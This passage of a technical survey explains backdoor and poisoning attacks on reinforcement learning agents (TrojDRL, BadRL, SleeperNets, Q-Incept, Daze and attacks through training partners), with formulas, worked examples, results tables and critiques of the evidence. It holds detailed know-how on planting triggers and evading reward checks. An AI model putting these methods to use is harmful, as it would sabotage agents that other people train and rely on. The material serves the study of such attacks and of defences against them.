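P̂(s′ | s, a) = Σ π₁(b | s) · P(s′ | s, a, b)

Here a is the learner's action, b is the peer's, π₁ is the peer's policy, and both sums run over b. A change in the peer's policy therefore changes the learner's effective rewards and dynamics, although the rules of the environment stay the same. But the attacker can only average outcomes that the environment already allows, so if an action earns the learner between 0 and 1 whatever the peer does, no peer policy can raise its effective reward to 2.

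### What a peer can force

In *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Mohammadi, Nöther and colleagues, 2023), the attacker controls the peer while the learner trains. The peer has a default policy that it would follow without interference, and the attacker tries to depart from it as little as possible. The paper measures the departure in each state by adding up the absolute changes in the probabilities of the peer's actions, so replacing one certain action with another counts as 2. It then combines the states with a norm, as Rakhsha and colleagues did for rewards and transitions. For the attack to succeed, the target policy must beat every alternative by a margin ε, counting only the states that the target policy visits. The margin must be larger if the learner may settle for a slightly suboptimal policy.

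The simplest example is a game with a single round. The peer plays a or b, and the learner can play a, play b or pass. The learner earns 1 for matching the peer, 0 for failing to match, and r for passing, where r is between 0 and 1. By default the peer always plays a, so the learner should too, but the attacker wants it to pass. If the peer plays a with probability q, the learner earns on average q for a, 1 − q for b and r for passing. Either q or 1 − q is at least 0.5, so the attack can work only if r is at least 0.5 + ε and the peer is unpredictable.

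If r is 0.6 and ε is 0.05, the peer has to cut its use of a from 100 to 55 per cent, a total change of 0.45 + 0.45 = 0.9 in its action probabilities. If r is 0.4, no peer policy works. An attacker who controlled the rewards could instead raise r to 1.05.

In larger environments, it can be hard to tell whether an attack exists. Mohammadi and colleagues proved this problem NP-hard by translating into it 3-SAT, a standard problem about satisfying a list of logical conditions. Checking a proposed peer policy is easy, at least when the learner visits every state, because the attacker again needs to compare the target only with policies that differ from it in one state. Finding a peer policy that works is hard because the peer's actions affect both the learner's reward in a state and how often the learner goes there, and the learner's score depends on the product of the two. The problem is easy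 if the peer can't influence movement between states and the target policy visits all of them. The hardness result concerns the worst case, so an attack in a particular small environment may still be easy to find.

The researchers also proved a lower limit on the cost of a successful attack:

cost ≥ ((1 − γ) / 2) · (largest χ) / (largest reward + γ · largest state value)

As in attacks on a known environment, χ is the amount by which another action beats the target action, but here it is calculated without a margin and with the peer following its default policy. In the one-round game with r at 0.6, the discount factor γ is 0 and the largest χ is 0.4, so the lower bound on the cost is 0.2, while the actual cost is 0.9. The bound is never more than 1 − γ. With a discount factor of 0.99, the guaranteed minimum cost is therefore at most 0.01, which gives a defender little assurance.

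Mohammadi and colleagues tested a gradual search for peer policies in two small environments. In a nine-state navigation task, the learner gains 5 for choosing the same direction as the peer and loses 5 otherwise, with bonuses in some states. The peer goes left by default, and the attacker wants the learner to go right everywhere. In a warehouse task, the peer sets customer demand and the learner decides how much stock to buy. The gradual search could find attacks with a much lower cost than a hand-written peer policy or a search that ignored cost. The cost rose as the required margin grew, or as the peer followed the attacker's policy less often, until the search found no attacks.

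Two further tasks used neural networks. In both, the learner's task is to reach a goal, and the attacker's aim is to make it stop a short distance away. In the first task, the agents move along a line, so the peer can block the learner. In the second, they move in a plane, where blocking is difficult, so the researchers added a penalty for coming close to the peer. When success was weighted heavily enough relative to cost, trained peers brought the learner's behaviour closer to the target than simple hand-written ones did. The researchers measured the average distance between the learner's action probabilities and the target's, which doesn't show how often the learner adopted the target exactly.

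As with altered terrain, the effect may not last after the interference stops. In the navigation task, once the peer starts going left again, a learner that keeps going right loses 5 on every step, before any bonuses.

### Opponents whose moves are the trigger

In *BACKDOORL*, Wang, Javed and colleagues (2021) observed that an attacker on the road can't edit another car's camera image but can drive in front of that car. So they used a short series of moves by the opponent in a two-player game to trigger their backdoor.

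The attacker still needs full control of training. Wang and colleagues consider a user who outsources training or downloads a finished agent from a malicious developer. The developer trains one policy to win and another to lose as fast as possible. A new agent then learns to imitate recorded games that follow the winning policy in ordinary play and the losing policy after the opponent makes the trigger moves. The agent has an LSTM, a type of neural network with a memory, so it can go on losing after the opponent returns to normal play. Because this memory fades, the losing policy has to work quickly.

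The table shows the results for four games between simulated bodies, some with four legs ("ants") and some with two ("humans").

| Game | Wins, normal agent | Wins, backdoored agent without trigger | Wins with trigger | Draws with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal (ants) | 51.0% | 49.9% | 23.8% | 2.4% |
| Run to Goal (humans) | 47.4% | 47.1% | 9.9% | 69.3% |
| You Shall Not Pass (humans) | 49.5% | 49.9% | 17.0% | 0% |
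| Sumo (humans) | 35.5% | 28.1% | 10.9% | 54.7% |

The trigger cut the win rate by 17 to 37 percentage points. Wang and colleagues report that defeats rose by 4 to 33 points, but this holds for only three games. In Run to Goal with humans, defeats fell from 52 to 21 per cent because most games ended in draws. In Sumo, even without the trigger, the backdoored agent won less often than a normal one, which might arouse suspicion.

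The experiment did not test normal agents against an opponent that makes the trigger moves, so some of the drop might come from the strangeness of those moves. Mohammadi and colleagues describe earlier work in which opponents learned behaviour that made trained agents with no backdoor perform much worse.

### Training partners that lose on purpose

In *Fox in the Henhouse*, Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2026) removed the need for the attacker to control training. The attacker publishes a ready-made agent, which a user downloads as a training partner. The partner observes the game as any player would and makes only legal moves. It has no access to the learner's observations, rewards or network.

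Most of the time, the partner plays to win. Occasionally it makes the trigger moves, and if the learner happens to respond with the target actions, the partner deliberately plays badly for a while so that the learner earns more than usual. Ordinary learning then raises the learner's Q values for the target actions after the trigger. The extra reward is real, unlike the false rewards in reward poisoning, but it stops when training ends. A later opponent who knows the trigger can prompt the same actions and exploit them.

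The paper's headline figures, with 3 per cent of the data corrupted, are a "peak" success rate above 90 per cent and an 80 per cent fall in the learner's return. The success rate comes from one combination, the video game Boxing with the PPO algorithm and an LSTM. The table gives the PPO results for all three games at the 3 per cent setting. The last two columns show the learner's return when its opponent makes trigger moves in 10 or 30 per cent of the game's steps.

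| Game | Network | Success rate | Return, no trigger | Return, 10% | Return, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | No long memory | 34.4% | 15.3 | 12.5 | 9.4 |
| Pong | LSTM | 48.0% | 14.1 | 7.5 | 3.7 |
| Boxing | No long memory | 35.0% | 87.6 | 69.4 | 57.1 |
| Boxing | LSTM | 91.3% | 82.6 | 67.9 | 13.1 |
| Surround | No long memory | 67.3% | 8.9 | 7.8 | 5.0 |
| Surround | LSTM | 83.2% | 9.0 | 4.5 | 0.7 |

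The success rate averages 57 per cent when six further tests with DQN are included. In Boxing with an LSTM, the return falls by 84 per cent when the trigger takes up 30 per cent of the game, but by only 18 per cent when it takes up 10 per cent. Networks without long memory, which receive only the ten most recent frames, lose 35 to 44 per cent of their return even when the trigger takes up 30 per cent. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to the delay between the target actions and their reward, which a network with a longer memory can bridge more easily.

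The 3 per cent is the chance, at each step of normal play, that the partner begins the trigger sequence. The sequence lasts several steps and a spell of deliberate losing may follow, so the attack shapes more than 3 per cent of the learner's experience.

These experiments include the control missing in 2021, at least for Pong. An unattacked agent did slightly better when its opponent made the trigger moves, so the moves alone don't explain the losses. The evidence that the attack is hard to notice is weaker. Liu and colleagues found that training curves for one Pong learner looked normal under attack. But for the Pong learner without long memory, benign return fell from 18.9 in an unattacked agent to 15.3 at the 3 per cent setting and 12.2 at 5 per cent, a drop that a user who knew the usual score could have noticed.

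In Boxing with an LSTM, the partner did nearly as well as the 2021 method, which had complete control of training and a success rate of 93.6 per cent. The new attack performed best in this combination, so the gap may be wider elsewhere. In a four-player volleyball game, success rates were 38 to 42 per cent. Attacks also worked when the partner was the learner's teammate and punished it for failing to take the target actions, although Liu and colleagues accept that sabotage by a teammate may be easier to spot.

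More training against normal opponents weakened both backdoors but removed neither. In the 2021 experiments, the extra training raised the agent's win rate under the trigger by 7 to 15 percentage points in three games and lowered it by 5 points in the fourth. In Surround, 128,000 extra steps reduced the supply-chain attack's success rate from 83.2 to 69.5 per cent.

### When every agent is learning

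When several agents learn together, the best policy for each depends on what the others do. The attacker's target is then a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies, one for each learner, in which no learner can gain by changing only its own. There may be several equilibria, just as traffic is stable whether everyone drives on the left or everyone drives on the right. The attacker therefore has to make the target the only equilibrium, or the learners may settle on another.

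*Reward-Poisoning Attacks on Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, McMahan and colleagues, 2022) sets a stricter goal for the attacker, who edits every learner's rewards in a shared dataset until each target action is the best one whatever the other learners do. The learners then don't need to predict each other, and the attacker only has to assume that they avoid actions that are always worse than another.

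Attacking the learners separately can waste effort. Suppose two learners each choose action 1 or 2. Action 1 earns 3 if the other learner also chooses action 1, and 1 if not. Action 2 earns 2 or 0 in the same two cases. Whatever the other learner chooses, action 1 earns 1 more than action 2, so an attacker who wants both learners to choose action 1 doesn't need to change anything. But an analysis that ignores the other learner's choice can miss this. If most of the recorded rewards are 1 for action 1 and 2 for action 2, action 2 looks better, and the attacker makes unnecessary changes.

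The stricter goal can require a very large attack, because the target action has to be the learner's best choice for every combination of the others' actions. Wu and colleagues constructed datasets for which the smallest successful attack grows in proportion to n · A^(n−1), where n is the number of learners and A is the number of actions available to each. With three actions, this factor is 6 for two learners and 405 for five. The dataset also has to include every joint action in every state. If one is missing, some learners may make assumptions about it that the attacker can't overturn.

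In *Data Poisoning to Fake a Nash Equilibrium in Markov Games*, the same group (Wu, McMahan and colleagues, 2023) relaxed both requirements for two-player zero-sum games. They proved that a pair of non-random actions is the only Nash equilibrium of such a game exactly when each player would do strictly worse by deviating alone. The attacker therefore needs only records in which at least one player plays its target action.

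In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the attacker might want both players always to choose rock. The only obstacle is that paper beats rock. The attacker therefore changes the winner's reward from 1 to −0.01 in the two records where paper meets rock, a total change of 2.02. Playing paper against rock is then slightly worse than a draw. In tests on another simple game, matching pennies, this approach changed the rewards by about half as much as the 2022 attack.

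The attacker can't generally impose a random mixture, such as rock half the time and paper the other half. Tiny changes in the estimated rewards shift the equilibrium probabilities, and learners with limited data are always somewhat uncertain about the rewards.

Learners that train by playing often stop at an approximate equilibrium, so making the target policy the only exact equilibrium isn't enough to ensure they learn it. Liu and Lai (2023), in *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on Online Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, therefore require that no joint policy far from the target be even an approximate equilibrium. Their attacker sits between the agents and the environment, sees every state, action and reward, and can change rewards or replace actions. They proved that in some games, neither changing rewards nor replacing actions can succeed efficiently alone, even if the attacker knows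 the whole environment. An attacker who does both can steer any learners whose average regret tends to zero towards a given target policy, without first knowing the environment or the learners' algorithms. The total deviation from the target and the total amount of tampering both grow more slowly than the number of steps.

### Compared with direct tampering

The equilibrium attacks require access to every learner's data or feedback, which is more than single-agent reward poisoning requires. An attacker who supplies a training partner doesn't have to break into any system. The learner receives the environment's unaltered rewards, so checking for altered rewards would not reveal the attack. A malicious simulator is more powerful because it also controls the observations and dynamics, but a user may be less wary of a downloaded opponent.

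Both attacks require preparation, however. Mohammadi and colleagues' gradual search needs a full model of the environment, and Liu and colleagues trained their partner, including a network that infers the learner's moves from what the partner observes, in the same games beforehand. Both attacks also depend on the peer having enough influence over the learner's rewards. In Pong, a player can do well while largely ignoring its opponent, and the supply-chain attack succeeded only 31 to 48 per cent of the time in the main tests at the 3 per cent setting. At the 5 per cent setting, the success rate rose to 55 per cent for a PPO learner without long memory.

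Training with other partners may weaken the attacker's influence without removing it. Mohammadi and colleagues' attacks became harder when the attacker controlled the peer only part of the time, but Liu and colleagues report that their backdoor survived training against a varied set of opponents. Mohammadi and colleagues leave the case of several learners to future work, since the attacker would have to predict how the learners respond to each other as well as to the peer.

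The partner in *Fox in the Henhouse* must keep a running total of its own rewards and switch between playing styles, which an ordinary neural network doesn't do by itself. The attacker therefore has to package extra code with the network, and a user who inspects that code might discover the attack before training begins.

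## Backdoors planted through rewards and stored experience

A training partner can influence a learner's rewards only through legal moves in the game. An attacker who has broken into the training machine can change the rewards directly and add a trigger to what the learner observes. The attacker can then try to plant a backdoor by rewarding the target action and punishing every other action whenever the trigger is present. Four attacks published between 2019 and 2025 show that whether this works depends on how the immediate reward compares with all the reward the learner could get later.

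### A fixed bonus for the target action

In *TrojDRL* (2019), Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues described what was, to their knowledge, the first backdoor attack on deep reinforcement learners. The attacker adds a trigger to a small share of the training states. In those states, the learner receives a reward of 1 for the target action and −1 for any other action. The attacker leaves all other rewards unchanged.

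The learners were of the actor-critic type, which trains two networks. One chooses actions, and the other estimates V(s), the value of each state. Training makes an action more likely if it has a positive advantage, meaning that it does better than the learner's average action in the same state:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

The penalty for other actions matters as much as the bonus for the target action. Suppose the learner takes the target action half the time in triggered states, and its choice has no later consequences. If the target action earns 1 and all others earn −1, the average reward is 0, so the target action has an advantage of 1. If every action earned 1, the average would also be 1, and every action's advantage would be 0.

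Kiourti and colleagues considered two attackers, both of whom can alter the learner's observations and rewards. The first runs training as an outside service and can also replace the learner's actions, which ensures that the learner tries the target action often enough. The second supplies a tampered environment and cannot replace actions, so it has to wait for the learner to try the target action by itself.

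In tests on six Atari games, the attacked learners took the target action 99 to 100 per cent of the time when the trigger was present. Altering 20,000 of 80 million training states, or 0.025 per cent, could be enough. In Breakout, where the player keeps a ball in the air with a paddle, Kiourti and colleagues counted how many states passed before the learner lost a life. With the trigger constantly present, learners attacked in the two ways lasted an average of 24 and 26 states, while a normal learner lasted 723, so the trigger was harmless unless the learner had been attacked. Without the trigger, the attacked learners lasted 660 and 621 states and the normal one 613.

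### Choosing the most damaging moments

TrojDRL spreads its triggers evenly through training. In 2023, Cui, Han and colleagues, in *BadRL*, argued that this wastes effort, because a wrong move at the start of a Breakout game may have no effect on whether the player fails. They gave each state an attack value:

attack value = Q\*(s, best action) − Q\*(s, target action)

Here Q\* is the action value under the best policy. In the two-state world from the first section, staying is worth 10 and moving is worth 9, so the attack value is 1 when the target action is moving. BadRL adds the trigger only in states whose attack value is high compared with other states it has encountered. It also adapts the trigger to the learner's network.

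The attacker needs estimates of Q\* and gets them by practising in a simulator of the unaltered environment. Cui and colleagues call the attack black-box because the attacker doesn't know the learner's algorithm. Unlimited practice in an accurate simulator is still a lot of access, and a company that trains on a private environment is unlikely to offer it.

The table compares the two attacks when each altered 0.002 or 0.003 per cent of training steps. "Score lost" is how far the learner's score falls, relative to a normal learner's, when the attacker uses the trigger.

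| Game | Success, BadRL | Success, TrojDRL | Score lost, BadRL | Score lost, TrojDRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 100% | 99.4% | 100% | 87.8% |
| Breakout | 100% | 26.8% | 84.9% | 3.1% |
| Q\*bert | 100% | 35.3% | 75.9% | 5.4% |
| Space Invaders | 100% | 15.9% | 76.1% | 32.6% |

BadRL also showed the trigger in only about 40 to 60 per cent as many states as TrojDRL during testing. These results don't contradict the success rates reported in 2019, because TrojDRL used roughly a tenth of its original poisoning rate in this comparison.

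BadRL combines selected states with an adapted trigger, and a later test suggests that the trigger accounts for much of the improvement. When Rathbun and colleagues gave BadRL and TrojDRL the same plain trigger in 2024, BadRL had the lower success rate in all six of their environments. They later suggested that this was because the states where the target action does most harm are also the hardest ones in which to teach it. With rewards of 1 and −1, the attacker can offset a difference of at most 2 between the two actions. If the target action reduces later rewards by more than that, the learner still does better by avoiding it, and BadRL selects the states where this is most likely.

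Cui and colleagues also proved that a backdoor is possible in principle if triggered states never occur naturally and each targeted state has a single best action. Under these conditions, the decision process can be altered so that its best policy takes the target action under the trigger and otherwise performs as well as before. The theorem does not establish that a fixed bonus produces this alteration.

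### Two environments where a fixed bonus fails

In their 2024 paper introducing SleeperNets, Rathbun and colleagues used two small counterexamples to prove that a fixed reward bonus can't always create a backdoor.

In the first example, the learner has two actions in a starting state. The target action ends the episode. The competing action leads to a state where the learner survives and earns a reward equal to the attacker's bonus on every later step. With a bonus of 1, a penalty of −1 and a discount factor γ of 0.9, the target action earns a total of 1 in the triggered starting state. The competing action earns −1 immediately and then 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9, for a total of 8, so the learner learns to ignore the trigger.

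With the usual discounting, the attack fails in this environment whenever γ is above two-thirds. Rathbun and colleagues put the threshold at one-half because their sum counts the first of the later rewards at full value, but the conclusion is the same. Showing the trigger more often doesn't help, because the comparison doesn't depend on the poisoning rate. A larger bonus would help here, but any bonus fixed in advance will fail in an environment with proportionally larger rewards, so the attacker has to know how much the learner stands to lose.

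The second counterexample shows why the attacker can't simply choose an enormous bonus. A learner can take a fast or a slow path to a finish, and the slow path has one extra stop. The fast path is better because the learner discounts later rewards. But if the trigger appears on a fraction β of steps and the learner collects a bonus c each time, every stop is worth βc on average. With a reward of F at the finish, the extra stop becomes worthwhile when

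β · c > (1 − γ) · F

In the published example, the bonus and the finishing reward are equal, so the learner switches to the slow path when β exceeds 1 − γ. At a discount factor of 0.99, the trigger would have to appear on more than 1 per cent of steps, far above the rates in the Atari experiments. At a rate of 0.5 per cent, though, a bonus of more than twice the finishing reward also makes the learner switch. Raising the bonus to solve the first problem therefore causes the second, and anyone watching the learner's ordinary performance could notice the detour.

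### Adjusting the reward to what follows

SleeperNets avoids both problems by making the reward depend on the value of the next state, s′. In a triggered state, the learner receives

R̂ = 1[a = target action] − γ · V(s′)

where the bracket equals 1 for the target action and 0 for any other. The learner judges an action by adding γ · V(s′), the discounted value of what follows, to the immediate reward. The two terms cancel and leave 1 for the target action and 0 for everything else. In the survival example with γ at 0.9, the surviving state is worth 10, so the competing action receives a reward of −9. Its later rewards are worth 9, for a total of 0. The target action leads to the end of the episode, which is worth nothing, so it keeps its full reward of 1.

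A second adjustment protects ordinary behaviour. When the learner moves from an ordinary state into a triggered one, the attacker takes the new state's value without the trigger, subtracts its value with the trigger, and adds the discounted result to the reward for that move. The learner's estimate for the move is then the same as if no trigger had appeared. In the example with two paths, an extra stop no longer benefits the learner.

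Rathbun and colleagues proved two theorems about the resulting environment:

- A policy is optimal in the triggered states if and only if it always takes the target action there.
- A policy is optimal in the ordinary states if and only if it is optimal in the original environment.

The first theorem holds because, after the cancellation, a triggered state's value equals the probability that the policy takes the target action there. The value therefore reaches its maximum of 1 only if the policy always takes the target action.

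In their second theorem, Rathbun and colleagues showed that the attack does not change the value of any policy in any ordinary state. The adjustments remove the trigger's effect from the equation for these values, so the old and new values satisfy the same equation. Any difference between them in one state must therefore equal γ times the average difference in the states that follow. The largest difference can then be no more than γ times itself, and because γ is less than 1, it must be 0. Since the values do not change, the ranking of policies does not change either.

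Both theorems assume that triggered states never occur naturally, that each triggered state corresponds to a single ordinary state, and that the attacker can add the trigger to the learner's whole observation. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026), a study on a small wheeled robot, questions how well the last assumption carries over to hardware, because an attacker may control only one of a real robot's several inputs.

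The formula also requires values that the attacker doesn't know. SleeperNets is an outer-loop attack, so it can estimate them from the complete episode by adding up the discounted rewards that followed each state. An estimate from a single episode may be too high or too low, but the errors average out over many episodes.

### SleeperNets in six environments

Rathbun and colleagues tested SleeperNets on learners that used PPO. The learners played two Atari games and a racing game, drove a car near a motorway junction (Highway Merge), steered a robot car around obstacles (Safety Car) and traded bitcoin (Trade BTC). In these tests, TrojDRL could not replace actions, and BadRL used its plain trigger. The bracketed figures in the table give benign return as a percentage of a normal learner's, capped at 100.

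| Environment | SleeperNets | TrojDRL | BadRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway Merge | 100% (99) | 57.2% (91) | 0.2% (100) |
| Safety Car | 100% (97) | 86.7% (81) | 70.6% (84) |
| Trade BTC | 100% (100) | 97.5% (100) | 38.8% (100) |
| Car Racing | 100% (97) | 73.0% (27) | 44.1% (98) |
| Breakout | 100% (100) | 99.8% (98) | 99.3% (84) |
| Q\*bert | 100% (100) | 98.4% (100) | 47.2% (100) |

TrojDRL was almost always successful on Atari but did worse on some other tasks. In Car Racing, the agents it attacked earned only 27 per cent of the normal return even without the trigger, so their owner would be unlikely to deploy them. On Highway Merge, SleeperNets reached 95 per cent success with a poisoning rate of 0.25 per cent. TrojDRL needed ten times that rate to pass 90 per cent, and the agent's return without the trigger then fell by 11 per cent.

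The comparison somewhat favours SleeperNets, because Rathbun and colleagues tried six combinations of settings for it in each environment but only two for each of the other attacks, then reported results for the best settings found. Each figure also averages only three training runs, too few to measure the weaker attacks precisely. In Car Racing, TrojDRL's success rate had a standard deviation of 47 percentage points, which means that it worked almost completely in some runs and poorly in others. Neither problem casts much doubt on SleeperNets' own success rate of 100 per cent in all six environments.

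The theory's adjustment for later value explains some of these results better than others. In Car Racing with the larger of two bonuses, SleeperNets succeeded 22 per cent of the time without the adjustment, 74 per cent with half of it and 100 per cent with all of it. On Highway Merge, however, it reached 100 per cent without the adjustment and with a bonus as large as TrojDRL's, so something else must have made the difference. Rathbun and colleagues credit the attacker's access to complete episodes, but the protection for ordinary states was also still switched on, and the experiment doesn't separate the two.

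### What a limit on rewards prevents

The reward of −9 in the survival example is also the attack's weakness, because a −9 can't be genuine in an environment whose rewards range from 0 to 1. With a discount factor of 0.99, the attacker would need a reward of −99. This weakness motivated Rathbun and colleagues' next attack, Q-Incept, which they presented in 2025.

The range check mentioned earlier would catch such a reward, and it never raises a false alarm if the defender knows the true limits. Clipping instead moves every reward outside the range to the nearest limit, so developers who clip rewards to stabilize learning protect themselves without intending to.

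Rathbun and colleagues illustrate the effect with nearly the same two-action environment as before. The target action ends the episode with no reward, and the competing action leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 on every later step. Rewards must lie between 0 and 1, so in the triggered starting state an attacker can at most set the reward to 1 for the target action and 0 for the competing one. At a discount factor of 0.9, the target action is then worth 1, but the competing action is still worth 9 because the attacker cannot change its later rewards. The learner ignores the trigger under both TrojDRL and SleeperNets.

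TrojDRL's stronger version, which makes the learner take the target action during training, doesn't change this comparison. This gives the learner more experience of the action, but the experience is accurate, so it learns more reliably that the action is worth only 1.

More generally, if rewards lie between L and U, an attacker who changes only the rewards in a triggered state needs

γ · (value after the competing action − value after the target action) < U − L

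A limit on rewards therefore protects the learner wherever one wrong action greatly reduces the total reward, but gives little protection where a wrong action hardly matters, because a small bonus is then enough to make the learner choose it.

Rathbun and colleagues say that all the earlier attacks rely on being able to set rewards of any size. This is true of SleeperNets but less so of the other two. Kiourti and colleagues chose rewards of 1 and −1 to stay within the normal range for their learners, and Cui and colleagues used the smallest positive reward in each game. A strict check might still catch the penalties, since some games, including Q\*bert, never give negative rewards. But an attacker who keeps rewards modest faces the problem in the example, where a bonus of 1 has to outweigh future rewards worth 9.

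In *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2022) had already found a similar limit for attacks that impose a target policy. Their attacker sits between the learner and its environment and interferes only when the learner departs from the target policy. With no limits on the altered rewards, the attacker can impose any target policy by changing rewards alone. When rewards must stay between 0 and 1, changing rewards fails in some environments and replacing the learner's actions fails in others.

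An attacker who can change both rewards and actions can always succeed against a learner with a good regret guarantee, even without knowing the environment in advance. The total interference needed grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes, so 100 times as many episodes require about 10 times as much interference. Rangi and colleagues also proved that no attack can succeed against every such learner with substantially less. A limit on rewards therefore hinders only attackers who cannot change the actions.

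### Giving the target action credit for another action

Q-Incept alters actions too, but only in the stored record. After an episode, the attacker looks for steps on which the learner did well, adds the trigger to the stored observation and changes the stored action to the target action. The learner then trains on a false history in which it saw the trigger, took the target action and got a good result. The attacker can also add the trigger to steps with bad results and leave the action unchanged, so that the learner associates a bad result with seeing the trigger and taking an action other than the target.

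In the two-action example, suppose the learner took the competing action and reached the rewarding state. The altered record lists the target action instead, so that action appears to earn the capped bonus of 1 plus later rewards worth 9, or 10 in total. The competing action is still worth 9. The table shows the same triggered state under each attack, with γ at 0.9.

| Attack | Target action | Competing action |
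|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 9 |
| Fixed rewards of 1 and −1 | 1 | 8 |
| SleeperNets without a reward limit | 1 | 0 |
| Either attack with rewards limited to 0–1 | 1 | 9 |
| Altered actions with rewards limited to 0–1 | 10 | 9 |

The last comparison has the same result at any discount factor because both actions now seem to lead to the same future. The bonus no longer has to outweigh a difference in future rewards, so even a small bonus is enough to decide between the actions.

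Rathbun and colleagues proved counterparts of the two SleeperNets theorems for an altered environment in which taking the target action under the trigger always leads where the best action would have led. The target action is then optimal in every triggered state, and the optimal policies in ordinary states are unchanged. All rewards stay within the original limits. The proof that the target action is optimal shows only that no other action is better, so ties are possible.

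The second result needs a new argument because the attack can now change a policy's value. A poor policy's value rises, since the target action now has better consequences than the policy would have achieved by itself. Even so, a policy that was originally optimal remains optimal. The attack doesn't lower any policy's value in an ordinary state, so the originally optimal policy is worth at least as much as before. The best policy in the altered environment gains nothing, because the attack gives it the same outcome it would have reached anyway, so no policy can exceed the original optimal value.

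### Seven environments with limits enforced

Q-Incept, the attack that Rathbun and colleagues tested, only approximates the one in their proof. An attacker doesn't know which action is best, so Q-Incept trains its own Q-network on the learner's experience and uses it to estimate which steps went well.

In the experiments, every attack had to keep its rewards between the lowest and highest the learner had received so far. The table gives success rates for PPO learners at the higher of two poisoning rates, averaged over five training runs. CAGE-2 is a simulated computer network that the learner defends against intruders.

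| Environment | Poisoning rate | Q-Incept | SleeperNets | TrojDRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q\*bert | 0.3% | 100% | 55.6% | 22.5% |
| Frogger | 0.3% | 100% | 0% | 4.4% |
| Pacman | 0.3% | 100% | 11.3% | 13.5% |
| Breakout | 0.1% | 100% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Safety Car | 0.1% | 100% | 87.0% | 54.0% |
| CAGE-2 | 1% | 93.2% | 0.1% | 5.6% |
| Highway Merge | 10% | 61.6% | 1.5% | 1.2% |

The reward limit stopped SleeperNets almost completely on Highway Merge, where the attack had succeeded every time in the 2024 tests at a twentieth of this poisoning rate. The limit made no difference in Breakout. Rathbun and colleagues point out that the target action there was standing still, which the player can often do for several steps without consequence. In Frogger, one badly timed move can end the game. A developer who relies on clipping should therefore consider how much harm a single wrong action can do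 in the task.

Q-Incept was least successful on Highway Merge, and Rathbun and colleagues give three reasons. All rewards in this environment are positive, so the attacker can't punish the learner for ignoring the trigger. Learners master the task quickly, which leaves little time for the attacker's network to learn. Episodes also end as soon as the car crashes, so the learner can lose a large share of its return by taking the target action, merging right.

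A further test supports the second reason. When the attacker started with a fully trained Q network, the average success rate rose from 62 to 93 per cent. Inaccurate estimates therefore seem to explain most of the shortfall, and an attacker who can practise in the environment beforehand would succeed more often than the table shows.

The researchers are less sure about CAGE-2, but they suspect the attack is harder there because there are many actions and because the target action, doing nothing, is a poor choice in every state. The attack's average success rate rose from about 30 per cent at a poisoning rate of 0.5 per cent to 93 per cent at 1 per cent and 100 per cent at 1.5 per cent. The two older attacks stayed below 6 per cent even at a poisoning rate of 2 per cent.

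CAGE-2 also provides the clearest evidence that Q-Incept works because it alters actions. A version that chose its steps and changed rewards in the same way, but left the actions alone, never got above 5 per cent. In the full attack, the share of triggered steps with an altered action rose from about half to 87 per cent during training.

Rathbun and colleagues describe Q-Incept's benign returns as better than or comparable to those of the other attacks. This is doubtful for Pacman, where learners poisoned at the lower rate of 0.1 per cent averaged 457 points under Q-Incept and 585 under SleeperNets. Results varied between runs by nearly 90 points in both cases, so the size of the difference is uncertain with only five runs.

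The attack might also be noticeable in other ways. Training a second network slowed the learner on Q\*bert to 730 steps per second, from 1,038 under SleeperNets. The altered rewards in Q\*bert looked ordinary, but the agent never took the altered actions in the stored record. A defender with a separate, trustworthy log of the actions sent to the environment could compare it with that record and find mismatches that a check on rewards alone would miss.

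### Optimal policies and trained networks

The theorems for SleeperNets and Q-Incept concern optimal policies in an altered environment, but the experiments used neural networks trained for a limited time on a limited sample of that environment. Rathbun and colleagues connect the two by noting that learning algorithms are designed to approach an optimal policy, but a trained network may stop well short of one. Q-Incept's theorem applies equally to Highway Merge and Breakout, yet the attack's success rate was 62 per cent in the first and 100 per cent in the second.

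Theory and experiment also differ on ordinary behaviour. According to the second SleeperNets theorem, poisoning at any rate below 100 per cent leaves the optimal policy in ordinary states unchanged. When Rathbun and colleagues raised the rate to 5 per cent on Highway Merge, benign return fell to an average of 77 per cent of normal, with wide variation between runs. The SleeperNets proofs, like those for known environments, treat every state separately, whereas a network shares its parameters between triggered and ordinary states.

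An attack may work without a guarantee of success. The counterexamples prove that fixed bonuses fail in some environments, but TrojDRL succeeded 98 per cent of the time on Q\*bert with no limit on its rewards. For a particular system, the size of the rewards and the loss from a wrong action are a better guide to the danger than whether a general theorem guarantees the attack's success.

Later researchers have used all four attacks as test cases, sometimes with changes. *ORAN-DEFEND* (2026), which studies defences for programs that control mobile networks, uses a version of SleeperNets that shows the trigger over a continuous stretch of an episode, whereas the original shows it at random steps. A defence that stops an attack in one paper may therefore not have been tested against another paper's version of that attack.

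All four attacks change the learner's rewards, which some attackers can't do. Rathbun and colleagues pointed out in 2026, when they introduced Daze, that several widely used robotics simulators only receive actions and return the next state, while the user's own program calculates the reward.

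## Backdoors planted through simulators and other supplied components

Few teams build everything they need to train an agent. Trial and error on a real robot is slow and expensive, so developers train in simulators, often ones that another organisation wrote. They also download training libraries and finished agents, and they seldom inspect parts that seem to work. According to *Beyond Training-time Poisoning*, users tend to pick designs that do well in published benchmarks and leave the code unchanged, because even small changes can noticeably worsen the results.

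Each supplier can affect the agent in a different way:

| Supplied part | What its supplier could change |
|---|---|
| Simulator | Observations and the effects of actions, plus the rewards if the simulator calculates them |
| Training library | Any experience that passes through it, for every agent that uses it |
| Training partner | The partner's own moves, as in the attack by Liu and colleagues |
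| Finished agent | The weights of its network |
| Outsourced training | All of these |

### Making the trigger costly to ignore

In Daze, an attack that Rathbun and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, the attacker supplies the simulator. The attacker cannot read or change the rewards but controls what happens after each action. The malicious simulator does not always carry out the action that the learner chooses.

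When the trigger appears, the simulator checks which action the learner chose. If the learner chose the target action, the simulator doesn't carry it out, and the task continues as if the trigger had never appeared, so the learner never experiences the harm that this action would do in reality. If the learner chose anything else, the simulator "dazes" it by ignoring its choices for a while and carrying out random actions instead, which usually reduces the reward it earns.

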